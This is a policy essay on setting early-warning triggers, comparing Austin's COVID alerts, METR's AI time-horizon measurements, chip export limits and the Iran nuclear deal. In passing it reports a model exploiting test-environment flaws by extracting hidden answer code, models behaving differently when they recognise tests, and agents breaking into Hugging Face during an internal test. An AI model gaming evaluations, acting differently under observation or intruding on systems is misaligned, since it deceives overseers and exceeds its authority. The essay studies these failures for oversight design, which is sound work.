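France's rule did worse than the four-stage rule on both counts, although it tracked intensive care patients, the quantity the planners wanted to limit. In Austin it would have started the red stage at 199 intensive care patients, and that number has to grow by only two-thirds to fill all 331 beds. If it doubles every two weeks, that takes about ten days, and people infected before the order continue to fall ill after it. Admissions give an earlier warning, and a reliable one, because a fairly stable share of admitted patients later needs intensive care.

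The comparison somewhat favours the designers' own triggers, because the designers tuned them in the same model they then used to judge the other rules, although they tested on new random epidemics. The outcome in Austin the following winter is better evidence.

In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Under the doubling formula, lowering the limit by 40% also lowers the trigger by 40%. Yang and colleagues reran their model and found that the orange and red stages had to start earlier. The city feared that an unexplained change would undermine public trust, so it waited to announce the earlier triggers until admissions began to rise, which still left people time to prepare.

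Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of patients in intensive care kept rising for 20 days after the trigger, peaking just below 200 on 12 January. The red stage lasted 48 days, much longer than the median of 14 in the earlier simulations, which assumed 331 beds. With the old trigger, the city would probably have run out of beds.

By late March 2021 the county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 residents, against 161 across Texas. The Austin area also spent fewer days under state-ordered restrictions that winter than any other area in the state. Yang and colleagues, who had helped to design the alert system, cite these figures as signs that it worked, but Austin differs from El Paso and Dallas in other ways that could also explain them. The narrow escape in January is stronger evidence, because the triggers were meant to keep the number of patients below a known number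 of beds and did so.

### A month's work for an AI model

AI policy has no signpost as direct as hospital admissions. The best-known candidate comes from METR, the organisation that worked with Karnofsky on if-then commitments. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then give the tasks to a model. They fit a curve of the form

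$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task and says little about how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

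*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of task that five models could complete: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimates in January, the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave a doubling time of four months.

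Suppose a government expects its current AI rules to become inadequate when a model has a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That tipping value is invented, and so is the first lead time in the table, which is for a regulator that already has the necessary powers. The eight-month lead time is how long the EU took to postpone its high-risk rules, and the 40-month one is roughly how long the AI Act took to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force. A one-year lead time would suit a fairly quick new law.

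| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every seven months | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 151 hours | 140 hours | 132 hours |
| 8 months | 76 hours | 42 hours | 25 hours |
| 1 year | 51 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 40 months | 3.2 hours | 10 minutes | 46 seconds |

With a lead time of one year, the government has to set its trigger at either 51 hours or 10 hours, depending on which doubling time it trusts. The town that set its trigger for the fastest plausible rise would choose 10 hours. But experts disagree about what is plausible. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40. By early March, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were "much too conservative".

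The fast recent growth may come partly from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered much of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, and some of that progress falls in the period since 2024. From 30 minutes up, difficulty rises fairly evenly, so the more recent growth is harder to dismiss.

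### A trigger above the top of the scale

Since 8 May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the three triggers for a one-year lead time, only the 10-hour one is below that limit. A government that had chosen 21 or 51 hours would have been waiting for a measurement that METR could not reliably make.

The readings were already uncertain below 16 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to show where it failed. METR also had only an estimate of how long people need for many of the long tasks. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The interval started below all three triggers and ended above them. Its two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at a doubling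 time of four months, which is longer than the lead time the trigger was supposed to protect.

In June the result also came to depend on a judgement about cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

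| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

With a trigger of 21 hours, the same test runs would therefore have put the model some way below the trigger, past it, or past the tipping point itself, depending on which of the three numbers was used. METR did not consider any of them robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is probably right, but a trigger that requires experts to weigh several other sources leaves much more room for argument than a count of hospital admissions.

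Readings also arrive late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, often longer, and skips some models. Its tracker covers only public models, while the most capable ones may stay inside a company for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR report of 5 November 2026 on three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. The lead time has to include this delay. If readings are four months old and horizons double every four months, the one-year trigger falls from 21 hours to about 10.

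The same report estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. This suggests that planners shouldn't treat the doubling time as fixed, although the index measures something different from the time horizon. If a government sets its trigger at 21 hours and the doubling time then falls from four months to two, the horizon reaches 167 hours after six months. When the new rules take effect six months later, it exceeds 1,300 hours, or eight months' work.

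On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set. Longer tasks should raise the ceiling of METR's scale, but they are expensive to prepare. To time two people on each of 50 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 16,700 hours of skilled work, more than eight working years.

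### Shortening the lead time

Ordinary lawmaking is too slow for a signpost that doubles every few months, as the last row of the table shows. If horizons double every four months, a government that needs 40 months to act would have had to start when models could do 10-minute tasks, a level they passed between GPT-4 and o1. Even if horizons double every seven months, it would have had to start at about the level of GPT-5. The AI Act's main high-risk duties start about 80 months after the proposal. With that lead time and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would be a task length of less than one second.

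Before the trigger is reached, Parliament can pass a law that lists the safeguards and gives a regulator the power to impose them within a month. Besides saving time, this makes the choice of trigger depend less on the doubling time, since the triggers in the top row of the table all lie between 132 and 151 hours. Austin's officials also prepared in advance, publishing their stages and triggers before the winter wave and relying on orders they could issue within days.

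Standing powers have to be created by law before anyone needs them, however, and the 40 months apply to that law. Another government can also override the powers. Austin had to loosen its first stay-at-home order on 1 May 2020 because Texas had decided to reopen, and the designers of its alert system aimed for goals that state and federal officials would accept. A national AI regulator could face similar pressure from a government that fears losing ground to foreign developers.

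Rules drafted in advance can also fit badly by the time they apply, like the certificates in the invented plan. A regulator would need some freedom to adapt the safeguards, which makes the power harder to get through parliament. A short lead time raises the trigger to a level where METR's measurements have been least reliable, so the government gains time only if someone can measure a 130-hour horizon when a model reaches it.

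### Whether task length is the right signpost

Another reply is that planners should not set triggers on task length at all. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work. Each has clear instructions and an answer a computer can check, and the people METR times are closer to new hires than to experienced staff who know the project. When its researchers judged the overall quality of a model's work instead of running automatic checks, measured performance was substantially lower.

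The November update found the same kind of gap. Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers but did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. If the danger is that AI will take over AI research, judgement may be the limiting factor, and a model could have a very long horizon on coding tasks without posing that danger.

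Records from inside the companies are another source. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like this to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's chart.

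The relevant success rate depends on the harm. A company that wants to hand over its research to AI agents needs them to fail rarely, so Naam's 80% success rate is a sensible test. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, so even a 50% horizon is too strict in that case.

Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's four percentages gives a rough 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are much shorter than METR's, but their doubling time of about five months is not far from METR's. If both trends continue, METR's series would reach 167 hours around May 2027, assuming it starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, and OpenAI's would reach 167 hours two years later. The projection is crude because the four percentages cover only tasks of up to eight hours and the agents' success varied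 widely between kinds of work.

For a measure that takes one year, the decision point depends on the choice of signpost. It was in May 2026 by METR's numbers and is in the spring of 2028 by OpenAI's. A government that doubts both would do better to watch something closer to the harm, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate that and published its report with heavy redactions, so a regulator would need a legal right to the same access.

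For a law that takes 40 months, the two signposts lead to the same conclusion. On OpenAI's trend, the trigger is a horizon of about 40 minutes, which its agents had passed by March. If current rules fail at a horizon close to one month, a government without standing powers should already have started creating those powers.

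## Actors who respond to the trigger: chip export limits and the Iran nuclear agreement

The sea rises at the same rate whatever trigger a council publishes, and the virus in Austin spread regardless of the city's alert chart, but companies and governments know the limits set for them and can react. Some change the quantity that a limit measures without reducing the danger, so anyone who sets a trigger for them has to consider how they will respond.

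### Signposts against an enemy

Military planners have long had to deal with actors who respond to their plans, and the word "signpost" came to DAPP from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army's long-range plans. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, identify events that could make an assumption false within the planning period, and choose signposts that would show this happening. Then they prepare "shaping" actions, which influence whether the assumption holds, and "hedging" actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

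Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and genuine. In one future they explored with the Army, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Nobody would have a reason to fake a UN intervention, but even several in a row might not prove that the UN had taken over the role. In another future, new weapons made the Army's long-range systems useless. Technology demonstrations would show this fairly clearly and give an approximate timetable, but an opponent could misrepresent them. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to prefer signposts that are hard to fake and to use several for each assumption. Where surprise could defeat the signposts, as with the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, they thought planners should start hedging immediately.

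They also described a signpost that nobody had a reason to fake. The oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet share of the market. Shell's planners therefore looked for Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list.

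An army's opponent has a reason to respond to its plans. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, a manual for all the armed services, treats contingency plans as "branches and sequels" to a larger campaign plan. A branch is a prepared option for changing course if the enemy or events disrupt the main plan, and a sequel is the operation that follows. A decision point is a time and place at which the commander expects to make a key choice. A US Department of Defense handbook makes identifying these points a separate planning step. Staff officers decide what information each choice requires and send people to collect it. They also test the plan against colleagues who play the enemy and respond to each move.

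The same armed services practise deceiving the other side's planners. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, on military deception, treats decision makers as the target. A ruse usually involves deliberately letting the enemy's intelligence services collect false information, according to definitions reprinted by The Lightning Press. If the enemy knows that a commander will move his reserves once 50 trucks cross a certain bridge, it can send 50 empty trucks across to make him move them.

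Commanders can protect their decision points by keeping them secret. Regulators usually can't, because companies cannot obey a limit they do not know.

### Four responses to a published limit

Suppose a government requires a safety certificate for every AI model that scores 70 or more on a public test. A developer that wants to avoid the certificate has four options:

- It can stay just under the limit by building a model that scores 69.
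- It can hide the model by using it only inside the company.
- It can rush the model to market before the rule applies.
- It can leave by moving to a country without the rule.

If a model that scores 69 is safe, a developer that stays just under the limit has done what the government wanted. The government has a problem only if the test misses part of the danger. The history of American chip exports shows how easily this can happen.

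### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. The second was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second. Both limits matter because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

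With $P$ for processing performance and $I$ for the transfer rate, the rule was

$$P \ge 4{,}800 \ \text{ and } \ I \ge 600.$$

Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, a designer could avoid the limits by lowering either number. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered $I$. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, and it later added the H800. These chips had the processing performance of the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this was legal, but BIS believed that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones.

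BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, $D$, which is processing performance per square millimetre of chip. For chips meant for data centres, the new rule was

$$P \ge 4{,}800 \ \text{ or } \ (P \ge 1{,}600 \ \text{ and } \ D \ge 5.92).$$

The Bureau of Industry and Security intended the second part, a density limit, to prevent future workarounds, such as buyers combining many weaker chips. A lower performance limit alone would also have covered discontinued chips and gaming cards, which pack less performance into the same area. The bureau also required exporters to notify it before shipping certain chips just below the limits, so it could see who was approaching them. The table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using performance and density calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

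| Chip | Processing performance | Density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | allowed | restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | allowed | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | allowed | allowed |

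Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported the end of sales of the two modified chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was not subject even to the notification requirement, which applied to chips with a performance of at least 2,400, or with a performance above 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The 2023 limits hurt Chinese buyers much more than the first ones had, because a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. But neither rule covered memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which is a great advantage when running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government halted H20 sales, then reversed that decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

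Nvidia took weeks to get under the first limits, while BIS took a year to revise them and another year and a half to act against the H20. A chip designer who knows the limit has the advantage because a regulator has to discover the new chip, judge how dangerous it is and write another rule.

### Limits that moved up

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the limits for a different reason, citing the need to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the normal refusal of export licenses with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although it has the same processing performance as the H100, which the government restricted in 2022.

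Under the new rule, only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit the limits. An exporter must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the country.

Case-by-case decisions shift the pressure from chip designers to officials. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three unnamed people, that he had pressed staff to speed up approvals. If the report is right, an applicant can benefit from pressure inside the agency that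 reviews its application, and no longer has to get a chip under a fixed limit.

### Renting, rushing and building at home

Chinese companies could also rent time on restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. CSET pointed out this gap after the 2023 revision and expected BIS to address it within a year. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, but the Senate had not voted on it by November. Then a scandal at Nvidia, involving allegations of Chinese spying, which China denies, made new restrictions likely.

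Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), based on unnamed sources, described Chinese AI companies trying to reserve capacity abroad by 12 November. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule four days later, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rush began before officials published anything, so even keeping the trigger secret would not have prevented it.

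In response to companies that wanted more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. The 2023 rule took effect after about 30 days. The EU, by contrast, gave providers of high-risk AI systems 16 months' notice of the new start date, and whatever they sell before then can stay exempt. Notice helps honest companies prepare, but it also gives others time to get ahead of the rule, so its length should depend on how much damage a rush to beat the deadline can do.

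The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the new limit on rented chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it will give companies based in China, or in other listed countries, more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 750 H100s. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, since otherwise a customer could stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. The rule's effect will depend largely on what BIS accepts as unlinked, though splitting up the chips also makes it harder to train one large model on them.

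Chinese companies can also leave the arrangement by replacing American chips altogether. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba, which warned that the new rule could affect its data centres abroad, had presented its own chip in September as the most powerful in China. CSET had expected the controls to push Chinese companies in this direction, but was unsure how far they would slow China's military use of AI. The revised limits don't settle that question, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted chips.

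### A year of warning in Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China set limits on Iran, which the other parties distrusted. The negotiators focused on "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials had estimated it at two to three months, and the agreement was meant to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

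In pathways terms, breakout time has to cover the lead time of the response:

$$\text{time left to act} = \text{breakout time} - \text{time to detect} - \text{time to agree}.$$

If inspectors need one month to discover a breach and governments need three more to agree on a response, a breakout time of one year leaves eight months for sanctions or other pressure to work. If breakout takes two weeks, Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb before the inspectors have reported the breach. Unlike the planners of a dike, the negotiators could control how quickly the threat developed, by limiting Iran's enrichment machines and the material it could feed into them.

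The nuclear agreement let Iran keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, with at most 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235. This is less than a third of the 25 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked the limits, uses as its benchmark for one bomb. Crossing the 300-kilogram limit would therefore warn the other parties long before Iran had a bomb.

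### The order in which the parties left

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves and restores its sanctions, although the IAEA has reported that Iran is keeping to the limits |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the 300-kilogram limit and then the 3.67% limit |
| January 2020 | Iran drops the limits on its enrichment machines |
| January 2021 | Iran begins to enrich uranium to 20% |
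| February 2021 | Iran ends the extra inspection rights it had granted under the agreement |
| April 2021 | Iran begins to enrich uranium to 60% |
| June 2022 | Iran removes IAEA cameras |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran shuts the inspectors out |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |

The United States had insisted on the limits in the Iran nuclear agreement, but it was the first to leave. American critics had correctly objected that the main restrictions would expire after 10 to 15 years. But the negotiators had planned mainly for Iranian cheating, and the agreement offered Iran little protection against an American withdrawal. Iran then exceeded the limits one at a time. It announced most of these steps and called them reversible, to press the European parties to make up for the American sanctions.

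The signposts worked during this period, as it was public knowledge within days that Iran had passed 300 kilograms. But the remaining parties responded slowly, because a strong response could have destroyed what was left of the agreement. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days, compared with about 12 months when the United States left.

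The agreement also had an almost automatic response. If a party complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and Iran's allies could not veto the return of the sanctions as they could veto ordinary sanctions. The United States tried to use this rule in 2020, but most of the council said it had given up the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, weeks before their right to do so expired, and the sanctions returned 30 days later.

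An automatic response can still come late if a government has to start it. In Iran's case, the response took a month once started, but it began more than six years after Iran's first breach, when the bombing had already happened.

### Losing the signpost

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return to the bombed sites. Iran's foreign minister declared the agreement obsolete after the sanctions came back. The sanctions were meant to punish Iran for breaking limits, but they also gave it another reason to stop the measurements.

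The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* reports that Iran had enriched it to 60%, compared with about 90% for a bomb. The material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a possible bomb. In November 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية*.

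The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, citing Reuters). Inspectors have since been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

Iran argues that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. A deputy foreign minister also suspected that the inspectors' real task would be to find out how well the American weapons had worked. The suspicion may be unfair to the agency, but a report on what survived would interest anyone planning another attack. Iran's refusal does not prove that it is building a bomb, because a monitored party will resist measurement that helps its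 enemies even if it has nothing else to hide.

### What AI developers and rivals can do

Developers can work around AI rules in the same way. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A developer can stay below that threshold and improve the finished model by having it use more computing power for each answer, which does not count as training. The H800 similarly kept its processing performance while meeting the export limits.

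AI is easier to hide than uranium. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems start when a provider puts a system on the market or into use, and METR's public tracker leaves out unreleased models. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use can therefore avoid both without meaning to deceive anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a trigger tied to release would have missed them.

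The model under test can also distort the measurement, as the cheating in METR's tests showed. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rivals can respond to a limit by taking customers or the lead from whoever obeys it. This is why Anthropic made its remaining promise to delay depend on its competitors. Governments have the same worry about other governments, and they have less information. The United States can't send inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and a trained model fits on a few storage drives. Data centres are easier to watch because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures are indirect evidence, but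 a year of electricity bills would be harder to fake than a score on one test.

### Surprise tests and several signposts

A regulator can publish the limit but keep the test questions and date secret. Developers then know what the rule requires but cannot prepare for a particular test. The questions have to change often because they may later end up in a model's training data. Surprise tests don't help if the limit applies to the wrong quantity. BIS would have gained nothing by measuring the H800's transfer rate unannounced, since the chip was under the limit.

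Several signposts make it harder to stay under all of them. Suppose a developer has a one in two chance of getting past any one test while its model is dangerous. If a regulator uses three independent tests and acts when any of them gives an alarm, the developer gets past all three with probability $0.5^3$, or about 13%. But if each test also gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models, at least one of the three will do so for

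$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of them. If the regulator waits for two alarms, false alarms fall to about 3%, but the developer's chance of escaping rises to 50%. The regulator could instead respond to one alarm with a closer inspection and to two with a halt. All of this assumes that the tests fail independently. If a model recognises test environments in general, it may pass all three at once, so at least one signpost should come from outside the laboratory, such as records of real use.

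### Inspectors and automatic responses

Inspection has the best record of these remedies. As long as Iran admitted inspectors, other governments knew its uranium stock to within a few kilograms. But inspectors need a right of access that continues during disputes, and a government at war will not grant one. An AI company in the regulator's own country is less able to refuse, because a law could make access a condition of selling a model or running a large data centre.

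The law should also treat the loss of access as a trigger. If a developer stops reporting or blocks an inspection, the regulator would act as though the model had crossed the limit. Otherwise a developer that expects a bad result would benefit from refusing the test. This rule would produce some false alarms, for instance when a company refuses to protect its trade secrets, so inspectors would need a duty of confidentiality. The rule would work much less well between hostile states. Governments treated Iran's silence as a grave sign, but the inspectors have not returned.

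An automatic response saves governments the time they would spend agreeing on what to do, and it makes a threat more believable. The Iranian case suggests keeping the first step small. The European governments hesitated for years partly because their only automatic response was the return of all UN sanctions, which would have ended the agreement. For an AI company, a first step could be continuous monitoring or a two-week ban on new uses of the model. One example is OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they can't clear an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI controls both the alarm and the activity, but a regulator never fully controls both, so a legal version would need to require the operator to stop and penalize it for continuing.

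### Triggers set on what rivals do

A company or government can also promise to stop if its rivals do. This answers the objection that only the careful party bears the burden of stopping. But each side then needs a signpost to track the other, which has reasons to mislead it, and neither may want to stop first.

Iran and the United States got stuck in this way. In talks that began in 2021, Iran wanted sanctions lifted before it returned to the limits, and the United States wanted both to happen together. They disagreed about much else, so the order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. Grossi has proposed small technical steps towards renewed inspections that need not wait for a political settlement, but Iran still wants the settlement first. Small steps that both sides take at the same time are safer for AI developers as well, because a rival that breaks its promise gains only days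 or weeks.

BIS tied a limit to relative strength without having to observe the rival. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has delivered 100,000 H200s at home, it may ship up to 50,000 to China. Both numbers are in the exporter's records, where BIS can check them. The cap covers only chips the exporter sells, so it does not count those that Chinese companies make.

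## A dated AI roadmap redrawn as a pathways map

Company thresholds, chip limits and agreements between rival states fail in different ways, and a pathways map would show them together. Writers have recommended this kind of planning for AI since 2022, but nobody appears to have published a pathways map of AI policy by the end of 2026.

### Proposals to use the method

In the first proposals, online essays from 2022 and 2023, a policy researcher suggested simulating AI developers, regulators and users as separate agents that each follow their own rules. Analysts would run the simulation through tens of thousands of futures and look for policies that do tolerably well in most of them, much as Kwakkel and colleagues did on the Waas. The researcher sketched how to apply this to unfair AI systems and to human extinction, but described both sketches as very rough.

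A 2026 proposal mentions DAPP by name. Its author wants a software model, and perhaps a consultancy, to help AI policy organisations find where their plans fail and prepare a response to each warning sign, so that they can act within a day. The author knew of nobody doing this work and doubted whether the signposts would be visible in time. Companies and governments keep their most important information secret, so a signpost may change only when it is already time to react. Planners would then have to prepare for many futures that never happen. This doubt is justified as long as outsiders see only released models, but it would weaken if a law gave inspectors the access METR had at Anthropic.

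Academic work has stayed more general. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that experts who bring predictions to policy debates can undermine trust when conditions are too uncertain to predict. Lempert prefers using several models at once and having experts and the public work out solutions together. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies that is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each body would set if-then triggers in advance, for example to suspend a system when a certain pattern of incidents appears, and would review its rules every three or six months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones, so quarterly reviews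 are safer. Xavier doesn't specify trigger values or the order in which measures would be taken, and acknowledges that the framework is untested.

RAND has run exercises that rehearse single decisions. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 of them, each two hours long, in which policymakers, researchers and company staff play through one of nine crises. In one crisis, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, within twelve months. At the same time, an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. Six groups played this crisis, and they repeatedly needed a credible way to check such claims (a signpost, in pathways terms) and a way to act faster (shorter lead times).

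Others have used backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a June 2024 workshop in Washington where participants imagined themselves in a future they wanted and described how the world had got there, using historical cases as a guide. Their stories of success included no rule for what to do if things went wrong.

### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at every cognitive task. In autumn 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, which assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. ControlAI's summary divides the response into three phases.

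| Phase | Aim | Means | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | Nobody can develop superintelligence | Laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately | 20 years |
| 1: Stability | The controls survive rivalry between states and rogue developers | International institutions | none |
| 2: Flourishing | People develop powerful AI that they control | A science of measuring intelligence, and engineering that builds in safety from the start | none |

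David Wood, a futurist who chaired a public discussion of the plan, lists the main rules of Phase 0 in his blog post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024). He writes that ControlAI wants governments to ban AIs that can break out of their environment and AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. Developers would need a valid safety justification before deploying a system, and separate licences for training, computing power and applications.

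ControlAI's plan is better than the invented certification scheme with its four dates. It specifies conditions that its policies have to meet, and the order of its phases makes sense because international institutions are easier to build while nobody is close to superintelligence. But it is still a single sequence, and the summary includes no instructions for a government that adopts only half of Phase 0 or adopts it five years late.

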